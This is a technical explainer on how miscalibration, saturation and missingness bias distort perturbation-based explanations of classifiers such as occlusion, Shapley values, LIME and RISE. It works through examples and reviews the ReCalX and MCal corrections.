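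Someone who can't randomise a model's weights can shuffle data instead. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) changes one property of a picture in steps, such as the colour of a cat's fur, and records the model's output at each step. It then shuffles the pairing of colours and outputs 10,000 times and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger effect than the shuffled ones, at a significance level of 0.01. This test needs only the model's outputs. It checks whether the prediction depends on the property, but it can't show whether that dependence came from training.

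### Comparing the change with run-to-run noise

For output-only methods that sample, the change after randomisation should be compared with the change between two runs on the same model. The tester explains each image twice with the trained network and twice with the random one, using new samples every time. Let r_T be the correlation between the two maps of the trained network and r_R the correlation between the two maps of the random network. If the sampling noise is independent, the expected correlation between a trained and a random map is approximately

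ρ × √(r_T × r_R)

where ρ is the correlation that the maps would have without noise. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of ρ. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. It applies to the ordinary correlation of signed scores and only roughly to rank correlation.

| Situation | r_T | r_R | Observed correlation, trained and random | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
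| Different maps, little noise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Same map, random network noisy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Same map, both networks noisy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 |

The middle row shows why the tester also has to repeat the run on the random network. Two runs on the trained network correlate at 0.8, while the maps of the two networks correlate at only 0.40. The whole difference comes from noise, because a random network often responds weakly and its map then contains more sampling error. A tester who repeated only the run on the trained network could mistake this difference for an effect of the weights.

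A generator of random maps no longer passes, since its two maps for the same model differ as much as its maps for different models. A program that seeded its random numbers with the model's outputs would still pass. Its map would be identical in every run on the same model and completely different under new weights, but would contain no information about which features matter.

The estimate becomes unstable when r_T or r_R is close to zero, and the tester then needs more samples. Taking k times as many raises a correlation between runs from r to

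kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Using four times as many samples raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, while a correlation of 0.2 needs sixteen times as many to reach 0.8. If r_R stays near zero even with that many samples, the random network has no stable map to compare, and the size of the scores before scaling is more informative than their similarity.

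## How unreliable probabilities distort explanations

An output-only explanation can pass both randomisation tests and still mislead its reader. If the model gives a probability of 99% where 80% would be right, the error carries into the explanation's scores, whether or not the map changes when the weights are randomised. Decker and colleagues found errors of this size in common classifiers after removing features, and output-only methods query the model on inputs altered in this way.

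### Calibration and its error

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For every class k and every probability p,

P(Y = k | f(X)ₖ = p) = p

where X is a random input, Y is its true class and f(X)ₖ is the classifier's probability for class k. Of all the photographs to which a calibrated classifier gives "bee" a probability of 80%, about 80% show a bee. The full definition is stricter and applies to the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that receive the same list, each class must occur as often as the list states.

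A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. For example, if two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each one 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its occlusion scores are all 0.

Decker and colleagues measure miscalibration with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the observed frequencies r with the stated probabilities q:

D(r ‖ q) = the sum over all classes of rₖ × ln(rₖ / qₖ)

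It is 0 if the two lists agree and positive otherwise. The KL calibration error, written CE below, is the average of D(r ‖ q) over all inputs, where q is the model's output for an input and r gives the class frequencies among all inputs with that output. If a two-class model always gives its prediction 99% and is right 80% of the time, the error is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.01) = 0.429

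The error is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the model predicts 90% instead of 99%, the error is only 0.044. The measure penalises near-certainty heavily because a model that predicts 99% gives only 1% to something that happens 20% of the time. Decker and colleagues chose it because it follows directly from cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

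For explanations, the model has to be calibrated on altered inputs. An altered input keeps its original class, so a photograph of a bee still counts as a bee after the method blacks out half of it. The model will make more mistakes on such pictures, so its confidence has to fall accordingly. If the whole picture is black and there are 1,000 equally common classes, a calibrated model gives each class a probability of 0.1%.

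*Local calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is generally impossible to measure the reliability of an individual prediction, and that the usual measures of calibration describe an average over the population. A tester can therefore establish that a model is overconfident on average when half the picture is missing, but not how overconfident it is about a particular picture.

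### Saturation

Suppose that the toy classifier is calibrated, including when features are missing. A second classifier uses the same formula with every number tripled:

z = −3 + 9x₁ + 6x₂ + 0x₃

Both classifiers predict the same class for every input, so they are equally accurate, but the second is far more confident.

| | Original classifier | Tripled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, all features | 0.982 | 0.999994 |
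| Probability without x₁ | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Probability without x₂ | 0.881 | 0.9975 |
| Occlusion scores of x₁ and x₂ | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.047, 0.0025 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.43, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.45 |

The occlusion scores shrink unevenly, so x₁ now scores 19 times as much as x₂, up from 2.5 times. When the logit z is large, the probability falls short of 100% by roughly exp(−z). Multiplying the logits by c leaves a logit of c without x₁ and 2c without x₂, so for large c the ratio of the two scores is about exp(c), which is 20 for c = 3.

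Overconfidence has the opposite effect on the Shapley values, whose ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Each feature is restored first in half of the orders, and either feature alone now raises the probability from 0.05 to above 0.95. If the logits grew without limit, every output would be 0 or 1, and a feature's Shapley value would be the share of orders in which restoring it changes the decision. x₁ and x₂ would then both get 0.5, while occlusion would give both 0. Overconfidence can therefore make x₂ look almost irrelevant under occlusion but almost as important as x₁ under Shapley values.

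Rounding can also easily erase small scores. If a commercial service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, it returns 1.00 for both the full input and the input without x₂, so the score of x₂ is exactly 0.

It is debatable whether any of these scores are wrong. They describe the second classifier correctly, because removing x₂ lowers its output by only 0.0025. A programmer who wants to know how the output responds to its inputs should accept them. But they would badly mislead a doctor who reads the map to learn how much each finding supports a diagnosis, since the calibrated probability falls by 10 percentage points without x₂. Decker and colleagues are concerned with the doctor's question, and they object that miscalibrated outputs don't reflect actual changes in how likely the classes are.

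### When a temperature changes the order

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by one positive number T, so tripling the logits is the same as setting T to 1/3. For explanations, it matters whether this scaling can change the order of the features.

With two classes, it cannot change the order that occlusion gives. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = σ(z / T) − σ(zᵢ / T)

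where σ is the curve that converts a logit difference into a probability, z is the logit difference for the full input and zᵢ is the one without feature i. The first term is the same for all features. The second increases with zᵢ at every temperature, so the feature whose removal leaves the lowest logit always comes first.

This argument fails with three or more classes, because the probability then depends on how the rest is divided among the other classes. Suppose the three logits are 0, 0 and −12 without feature a, and 0, −0.5 and −0.5 without feature b, with the class of interest listed first. At T = 1, that class has a probability of 0.50 without a and 0.45 without b, so b matters more. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.58, so a matters more.

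Shapley values can change order even with two classes, because they combine outputs from different parts of the curve. With three features a, b and c, most of the outputs cancel when we subtract one value from the other:

φ_a − φ_b = ½ × [f(a) − f(b)] + ½ × [f(a, c) − f(b, c)]

Let the logit be 0 for a alone, 0.8 for b alone, 4 for a with c and 2 for b with c.

| | f(a) | f(b) | f(a, c) | f(b, c) | φ_a − φ_b |
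|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.982 | 0.881 | −0.044 |
| T = 2 | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.026 |

At temperature 1, b leads by 0.044, but at temperature 2, a leads by 0.026. The advantage of a appears when c is present. At temperature 1, the outputs in that case lie on a flat part of the curve, so most of the advantage doesn't show. Doubling the temperature moves them to a steeper part. The order also changes for LIME with equal weights, which gives exactly the same two leads, and for the exact form of RISE, which gives leads half as large.

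On the logit, feature a leads by 0.6 at T = 1 and by 0.3 at T = 2. Using one temperature for all queries only rescales the logits, so it can't reorder features for any method that combines the logits linearly. Explaining the logit therefore avoids this problem, but the scores are no longer in percentage points, which most readers find easier to understand.

### Useful features that look harmful

Miscalibration has a clearer effect on explanations of a model's overall performance. These global explanations ask how much a set of features helps the model to predict the true class, averaged over the data. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set S as

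v(S) = average loss with no features − average loss with the features in S

The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln(probability of the true class). A set has positive power if keeping its features lowers the loss.

To see how calibration comes in, consider all inputs for which the model returns the same list q when it sees only S. Let r be the true class frequencies among them. Their average loss is

−(the sum of rₖ × ln qₖ) = H(r) + D(r ‖ q)

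where H(r) is the entropy of r, the uncertainty that would remain even with the right probabilities. If we average over all outputs, the second term becomes the calibration error. The first becomes H(Y) − I(S), where H(Y) is the entropy of the class frequencies in the whole dataset and I(S) is the mutual information between the model's output and the true class. It measures how far knowing the output reduces the uncertainty about the class. The average loss with the features in S is therefore

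H(Y) − I(S) + CE(S)

With every feature replaced by a fixed value, all inputs become identical and the model returns one list q₀ for all of them. The loss is then H(Y) + D(P_Y ‖ q₀), where P_Y stands for the class frequencies in the data. Subtracting gives the result of Decker and colleagues:

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ q₀) + I(S) − CE(S)

The measured power of a feature set equals the bias of the baseline output, plus the information about the class, minus the calibration error.

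The baseline bias is positive whenever the model's output for an empty input differs from the class frequencies. If 10% of patients have a disease and the model gives 50% for an empty record, the bias is 0.368 nats. The bias adds the same amount to the power of every non-empty feature set, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Features that the model ignores still get the correct power of 0, because the output stays at 50% and the calibration error, also 0.368 nats, cancels the bias.

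This form of the baseline term requires a constant output. Blurring hides the features only partly, so the output still varies between images. The baseline term then becomes the model's calibration error on blurred images minus its information on them, and measured power is only the gain over a blurred image.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the baseline output is 0.5, so the bias is 0. With the features in S, the model predicts each class half the time, and 80% of its predictions of each class are correct. The table shows how the measured power changes with the model's output confidence.

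| Stated confidence | Information | Calibration error | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.193 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.044 | 0.148 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 0.193 | 0.429 | −0.236 |

The features raise accuracy from 50% to 80% in every row, but at 99% confidence their measured power is negative, so they look harmful. Guessing 50% gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats per input. The overconfident model's loss is 0.010 nats on each correct prediction and 4.605 on each wrong one, which averages 0.929 at 80% accuracy. The power turns negative once the confidence exceeds about 96%.

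Such errors can also reverse a ranking. A set that supports only 60% accuracy has a power of 0.020 when the model's confidence is also 60%. It would rank above the much more informative set on which the model is 99% confident.

If the model is calibrated for every feature set, including the empty one, both error terms are zero and v(S) equals I(S). The model doesn't have to be good for this to hold, because I(S) counts only the information in the model's output, which may be much less than the features could provide.

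### A bound for single explanations

Most users want an explanation of one prediction, for which the decomposition gives no answer. Decker and colleagues therefore compare the actual explanation φ with φ*, the explanation that the same method would give if the model were perfectly calibrated for every feature set. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × the sum of (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 × CE_max + √(8 × ln(1/δ))

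where CE_max is the largest calibration error over all feature sets. This version covers methods of the form φ = A v with limited entries in A, such as Shapley values and LIME.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and their squared difference is at most 4. The bound is therefore true at this confidence level for any model, however badly calibrated. The second term drops below 4 only when the confidence level is below 86%, and it doesn't shrink when calibration improves. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, where φ and φ* are the same, the bound at 50% confidence allows an average squared difference of 2.4.

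For Shapley values, a short calculation leads to the same constants and shows which part is useful. Take φ* to be the explanation computed from the observed frequencies instead of the stated probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the two differ for any class by at most √(D(r ‖ q) / 2), so the squared error of an output averages at most CE_max / 2. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, which gives an average squared error of at most

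2 × (CE_max / 2 + CE_max / 2) = 2 × CE_max

This is the first term. The second comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to a single quantity between 0 and 4. The inequality works well for averages of many independent observations, but a single explanation is only one observation, so the resulting bound excludes almost no values.

Over many inputs, the mean squared difference between actual and ideal Shapley values is at most 2 × CE_max. By Markov's inequality, the squared difference for a single input is at most 2 × CE_max / δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound goes to 0 as calibration improves, but at 95% confidence it is informative only if CE_max is below 0.1.

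The average version also allows large errors. A CE_max of 0.01 allows a typical difference of √0.02 ≈ 0.14 per feature. With 49 patches, the Shapley values add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.02, and an error of 0.14 could easily obscure them.

An upper bound also can't show that poor calibration does any damage, because it only limits how far an explanation can drift. An explanation of a badly calibrated model may still rank every feature correctly, as occlusion does for the toy classifier with tripled logits. The study's abstract claims to prove that miscalibration "directly undermines global and local explanation quality". The decomposition supports this for global explanations. For local ones, the examples with the tripled logits and the changing Shapley order are better evidence than the bound, because they show actual distortions.

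In practice, calibrating a model on intact inputs alone is not enough, because the bound depends on CE_max, which covers every feature set the method uses.

### Errors measured on real models

Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error of uncorrected models at different removal levels, using at least 5,000 unseen examples per estimate. On tabular data, they tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) and a ResNet adapted to tables, replacing each removed value with the feature's mean. The averages and maxima below are across removal levels.

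| Dataset | MLP, average | MLP, maximum | ResNet, average | ResNet, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Covertype | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
| Credit | 0.213 | 0.476 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Pol | 0.174 | 0.674 | 0.285 | 0.863 |

The maximum KL errors range from 0.012 to 0.863. For a two-class model that is right 80% of the time, an error of 0.012 corresponds to a stated confidence of about 86%, and 0.863 to about 99.9%. These equivalents give only a sense of scale, because the measured errors are averages over many different outputs. KL error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

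The ImageNet experiments used two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and DenseNet121), a vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions.

| Model | Zeros, average | Zeros, maximum | Blur, average | Blur, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.247 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.163 | 0.377 | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| ViT | 0.094 | 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
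| SigLIP | 0.072 | 0.201 | 0.026 | 0.055 |

The maximum errors range from 0.037 to 0.418. For three of the four models, blurring causes a much smaller error than replacing pixels with zeros. This is plausible because a blurred image looks more like an ordinary photograph. But ResNet50's maximum error is almost the same with both methods, so switching to blur doesn't help every model.

The error also tended to rise steadily as more values were removed, for both network types across ten tabular datasets. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) saw the same tendency in DenseNet, ViT and SigLIP. The later version added ResNet50, whose error is instead largest when little is missing. The tabular ResNet's error barely changes on Credit, where it has an average of 0.072 and a maximum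 of 0.083, but on Electricity its average is only about a quarter of its maximum.

These differences affect some explanation methods more than others, because the methods query the model at different removal levels. With 49 patches, occlusion never removes more than 2% of the image. RISE with p = 0.5 removes roughly 36% to 64% in most of its queries, and Shapley values give every removal level the same total weight. Occlusion should therefore be distorted less than Shapley values on ViT, and comparatively more on ResNet50. The measurements don't test this, since they concern the models' outputs rather than the explanations.

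The measured maxima may also understate the problem. The bound refers to the worst single feature set, but the experiments pool many random sets with the same removal level, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its predictions whether the left or the right half of the picture is missing, but is right 95% of the time in one case and 65% in the other. The pooled accuracy is 80%, so the pooled error is 0, although the separate errors are 0.094 and 0.061. An explanation map of this model would misstate the importance of the two halves even though the model looks perfectly calibrated at that removal level.

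### Missingness bias

Removing features can also push a model towards particular classes. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from brain scans. A vision transformer correctly predicted "tumour" for a complete scan and when only some of the relevant parts were visible. When they blacked out irrelevant parts, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

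Across the dataset, blacking out patches shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers left visible the central patches, which were the most likely to contain the tumour. The shift tended to grow as they blacked out more patches.

The standard measure comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. It compares how often the model predicts each class on altered and on intact inputs:

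missingness bias = D(class frequencies among predictions on altered inputs ‖ class frequencies among predictions on intact inputs)

If a model predicts "tumour" for 60% of intact scans and 30% of altered ones, the bias is 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) = 0.184. According to Sridhar and colleagues, the 2022 study also found that attributions from strongly biased models fail common tests, such as removing the highest-scoring features. They add that the bias also occurs in models trained on ImageNet, whose images tend to vary more than medical images.

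To see how this affects a map in the toy classifier, suppose the class of interest is "tumour" and blacking out any patch lowers the logit by 1.5, regardless of what the patch contained.

| Occlusion scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tripled logits | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Shift of −1.5 per removed patch | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

x₃ now gets a positive score, although its content has no influence on the prediction. Overconfidence could not have caused this. If removing a patch leaves all logits unchanged, it also leaves the probabilities unchanged at any temperature. On the logit, the shift adds 1.5 to every score, so the order stays the same, but in a large picture the irrelevant patches can dominate through sheer numbers. Suppose that 47 of 49 patches are irrelevant and that each removal lowers the logit by just 0.2. The irrelevant patches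 then receive 9.4 in total, and the two relevant ones 5.4.

Here too the scores are accurate in a narrow sense, because the model does respond to the black patch. The mistake is to attribute that response to what the patch covered.

Sridhar and colleagues distinguish this class shift from the wrong confidence that Decker and colleagues study. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so it can't move a prediction from "healthy" back to "tumour". A correction has to treat the classes differently, as Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, does.

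However, both faults can raise the KL calibration error, so a large KL error alone doesn't show which fault a model has. For example, if half of the patients have a tumour and the model's average probability for "tumour" falls to 20% on altered scans, its KL calibration error must be at least 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.223, no matter how the individual probabilities vary.

The bias measure counts only the predicted classes, so it misses opposite errors that cancel out. If a model classified half of the tumours as healthy and an equal number of healthy scans as tumours, the class frequencies would stay the same and the bias would be 0.

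It can also flag a model that behaves perfectly. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and the method removes the whole scan. The model can then do no better than predict "healthy" for everyone, with a probability of 60%. The share of "healthy" predictions rises from 60% to 100%, and the measure returns ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.511. Average probabilities are fairer here, because a calibrated model's average for "healthy" stays at 60% however much of the scan is removed. When some classes are more common than others, a tester should look at both the share of predictions and the average probabilities.

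### Recognising the faults in practice

A small experiment can distinguish the two faults. It removes random features from labelled inputs at several removal levels, replacing them with the explanation method's baseline value, and records the predicted class, its probability and whether the prediction is correct. The figures below are invented and describe two models on scans, half of which show a tumour.

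| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Predicted "tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, intact scans | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Model A, half of each scan removed | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Model B, half of each scan removed | 75% | 75% | 28% |

Model A is overconfident. Its confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. Most of its probabilities will be close to 0 or 1, so an occlusion map will show very low scores except where removing one patch changes the decision. Comparing maps of the probability and the logit is a quick additional check. If a feature matters in the logit map but vanishes from the probability map, saturation is probably the cause. Ordinary interactions between features can also make the maps differ, so this comparison doesn't replace the labelled data.

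Model B has a missingness bias. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, so those two columns alone would not reveal a problem. But in 1,000 scans it predicts "tumour" 280 times and "healthy" 720 times. If 265 of the tumour predictions and 485 of the healthy ones are right, its accuracy is 95% when it predicts "tumour" and 67% when it predicts "healthy". Its maps would give large areas of unremarkable tissue positive scores for "tumour" and negative scores for "healthy".

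Counting predicted classes requires neither the labels nor the probabilities needed to check confidence, so it works even when a service returns only a class name. Repeating the count with another baseline value helps to find the cause of a shift in predictions. If black patches push predictions towards "healthy" and grey ones push them towards "tumour", the replacement colour is driving the shift, and a map made with either colour will partly show the model's reaction to that colour.

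## Correcting the outputs before explaining

If a model is overconfident or shifts towards one class when features are missing, a tester can correct its outputs without changing its weights. The explanation method still queries the original model, but a small function adjusts each output before the method uses it. In the notation φ = A v, the correction changes v but not A.

### Calibrating on intact images

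In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) ran an early test of whether calibrating a classifier improves its saliency maps. They used five combinations of network and dataset, with images of everyday objects, dishes and birds and accuracies from 45% to 82%. They calibrated each network with temperature scaling and, separately, with Dirichlet calibration, using 2,500 or 3,000 intact images. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a matrix, adds a constant for each class and applies the softmax function again, which can change the predicted class. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.07–0.20 to 0.02–0.05.

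They then explained 2,500 other images per dataset with RISE, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Meaningful Perturbation (MP). MP looks for a small, smooth mask that destroys the prediction, by minimising

λ × (amount hidden) + β × (roughness of the mask) + (probability of the class on the masked image)

Scafarto and colleagues call MP model-agnostic, but they solved its optimisation problem with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. RISE is therefore the only strictly output-only method in the comparison. They left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered computationally demanding and not fully suited to images. They also dropped three methods that use the model's internals and that calibration had hardly affected in early trials.

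Calibration changed the maps from RISE and MP most, while those from gradient methods changed little. RISE and MP also improved most in a deletion test, which blurs the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class probability falls. The maps from MP became much smoother and more stable under small amounts of noise.

Some of this may have other causes. Calibration changes the size of the probability term in MP's formula relative to the two penalties. The researchers had not tuned the penalties' weights, so calibration may have partly substituted for tuning. The deletion test also ran each map on its own version of the network. Scafarto and colleagues divided each curve by its starting value to make the versions comparable, but this doesn't remove the difference entirely. In the toy example, the features come in the same order with the original and the tripled logits, but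 the areas under the curves are 0.55 and 0.51. Random maps gave similar curves before and after calibration, which suggests that this effect was small in the researchers' data. Running the deletion test for both maps on the same network would be a cleaner comparison.

Their best evidence comes from repeating the MP experiment at several fixed temperatures. The deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network. If softer outputs were all that mattered, the area should have kept falling as the temperature rose.

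### One temperature for all queries

The networks in that study were calibrated only on intact images, but an explanation depends mostly on altered ones. Suppose a model has 90% confidence both on intact images and on images with half the patches missing, but is right 95% of the time on the intact images and 75% of the time on the altered ones. Calibrating on the intact images gives a temperature of about 0.75, which raises the confidence from 90% to 95%. On the altered images, this increases the KL calibration error from 0.092 to 0.225. Calibrating on the altered images would instead give a temperature of 2, which lowers the confidence from 90% to 75%.

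Decker and colleagues observed this kind of damage in real models. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on intact inputs, raised the maximum error of their vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.306 when zeros replaced the removed pixels. The maximum error rose in seven of eight combinations of tabular dataset and network, and in two of eight combinations of image model and replacement, both involving the vision transformer. For the other three image models, temperature scaling at least halved the error in some settings, but its success on intact inputs is weak evidence that it will work on altered ones.

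### ReCalX

ReCalX, the correction that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each range of removal levels. Decker and colleagues set out the algorithm in their earlier workshop version:

1. Divide the removal levels from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, take 200 labelled validation examples and make 10 altered copies of each, removing random features at a level within the bin. Use the same baseline value as the explanation method.
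3. Query the model on all 2,000 altered inputs and store the logits.
4. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected probabilities and the true labels.
5. While computing an explanation, divide the logits of each query by the temperature for its removal level.

Ten bins require 20,000 queries, as many as 20 maps with 1,000 queries each, and the temperatures can then serve for every later explanation with the same baseline value. The fitting doesn't require further queries, because changing the temperature only rescales the stored logits. A service that returns probabilities instead of logits is enough, provided it lists every class without heavy rounding. The corrected probability is

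pₖ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

which turns 90% into 75% at a temperature of 2, as before.

It makes sense to fit the temperature by minimising cross-entropy because this loss includes the calibration error, as the decomposition of predictive power showed. The only other part of the loss that depends on the model is the information in the output, which a fixed temperature can't change because the scaling is reversible. Any reduction in the loss at a given removal level must therefore come from better calibration.

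The table gives maximum errors for some of the models, including those with the smallest and largest reductions on tabular data.

| Data and model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with zeros, ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet with zeros, ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet with blur, ViT | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Covertype, MLP | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.006 |
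| Electricity, ResNet | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Credit, ResNet | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Pol, MLP | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.168 |

The reductions range from 6.9% to 92.3% on tabular data and exceed 80% for every image model. Decker and colleagues found that a few hundred validation examples are enough to get most of the improvement, and that using more than ten bins adds little.

ReCalX can also give a score to a feature that the model ignores, because its temperature depends on how many features are missing, not which ones. Suppose the temperature for the toy classifier is 1 for the full input and 2 when one feature is missing. Occlusion then gives scores of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.10. Removing x₃, which the model ignores, leaves the logit at 4, but the higher temperature lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88. With 49 patches, occlusion avoids this problem because the full image and every image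 with one missing patch fall into the same bin and get the same temperature. Shapley values are still affected, since nine of the 49 steps from an empty image to a full one cross into another bin. The effect is spread over all patches, so it is likely to raise the background of the map more than it changes the order of the patches.

### Better explanations or softer outputs?

To test the explanations themselves, Decker and colleagues ranked the features of tabular datasets by their average Shapley values, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. On the electricity data, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and 24% with the original one, averaged over three training runs. Wherever the rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss.

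This is good evidence that the corrected ranking finds features that matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about what the original model uses, because retraining produces a new model. If two columns are identical and the original model uses only one of them, removing that column doesn't hurt performance after retraining, because the new model can use the other.

The workshop version instead compared the maps for 200 images with the regions people considered important, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Agreement improved for all three models, with both Shapley values and LIME.

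The study also reports lower sensitivity, meaning that the explanations changed less when the input changed slightly. Both average and maximum sensitivity fell for every combination of four image models, three explanation methods and two replacements, which makes 48 comparisons. The average for LIME on the vision transformer fell from 1.50 to 1.16 with zeros as the replacement, but the maximum for occlusion on DenseNet121, also with zeros, fell only from 0.777 to 0.776.

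Softer outputs could produce this result on their own. At a high temperature T, the probability of class k is approximately

1/n + (zₖ − average logit) / (nT)

so every attribution shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If sensitivity measures the absolute change in the scores, a tester can make it as low as desired by raising the temperature until the model's probabilities are useless.

Dividing the change by the size of the original map removes the effect of shrinking. But high temperatures also bring the explanation closer to that of the logit relative to the average logit, which can be more stable because it doesn't saturate. On a relative scale, two unrelated maps of equal size differ by √2, or about 1.41. Kernel SHAP's average changes were between 1.40 and 1.71 before correction and between 1.13 and 1.66 after. If these figures are relative, even the corrected maps differed about as much as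 unrelated maps in several cases, probably because of sampling noise.

Occlusion has no sampling noise, and its average sensitivity fell by 8% to 19%. To check whether calibration caused the drop, a tester could double all the temperatures and measure sensitivity again. If it falls further, softer outputs are enough to explain the drop. Because softer outputs might be the cause, the lower sensitivity is weaker support for ReCalX than the retraining result.

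### MCal

Since no temperature can correct a missingness bias, Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal, which replaces the list of logits z with

R(z) = W z + b

where W is a matrix with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. W can mix the logits of different classes, and b can raise the logit of a class that the model neglects when features are missing. With four classes this takes 20 numbers, but with 1,000 it takes about a million. Sridhar and colleagues recommend penalising large values or allowing only the diagonal of W when there are many classes, since the full matrix can otherwise overfit.

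The tester fits W and b by removing features from an input and adjusting them so that the corrected output reproduces the class the model predicted for the intact input. Training therefore doesn't require true labels. In the experiments, training took 5,000 steps and at most five seconds. Like ReCalX, MCal works best with a separate correction for each removal level.

Sridhar and colleagues prove that the training objective is convex, so every local minimum is global and a suitable optimiser can't get stuck in a poor solution. In contrast, the result of retraining a deep network can depend on the starting weights. MCal's guarantee covers only how well the map fits the training examples, not whether the probabilities are accurate or the explanations improve. If an affine map can separate the training examples perfectly, the loss has no finite minimum, because larger values of W always reduce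 it further.

The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. For the retrained models in the table, each feature had a 50% chance of removal during training. The figures are missingness biases averaged over removal levels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained | MCal |
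|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (tabular) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (heart-rate data) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

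MCal had the lower bias on seven datasets, while retraining did about eleven times better on brain MRI. The comparison gave MCal an advantage, because it used a separate correction for each removal level, while retraining produced one model for all levels. A single MCal correction typically did worse than retraining. Retraining also sometimes beat MCal in longer training runs on the tabular data. The results support MCal as an alternative that needs little compute, but they don't show that an affine map is generally better than retraining.

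Sridhar and colleagues also report better LIME and SHAP explanations on brain MRI. They measured how much confidence the model loses when only the top-ranked patches remain, and how much it loses when those patches are removed. Both losses fell after correction, but a better ranking should lower the first and raise the second. A model trained to keep its prediction when patches are missing would be expected to show both drops even if the ranking stayed the same. Repeating both measurements with a random ranking would show how much of the change is unrelated to the explanation.

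### When the removed feature was decisive

ReCalX corrects the model's outputs towards the true label, while MCal corrects them towards the model's own prediction on the intact input. Both targets stay the same when a patch is removed, even if that patch contained the whole tumour.

Suppose a scan has a tumour logit of 4, which falls to −1 when the method blacks out the decisive patch. Healthy scans with one patch missing have a logit of −4. MCal can learn to add 2.5 to the logit of scans with a missing patch, which raises the tumour scan to 1.5 and the healthy ones to −1.5. If the intact logit stays at 4, the patch's occlusion score falls from 0.71 to 0.16. With larger values of W, the score approaches 0.

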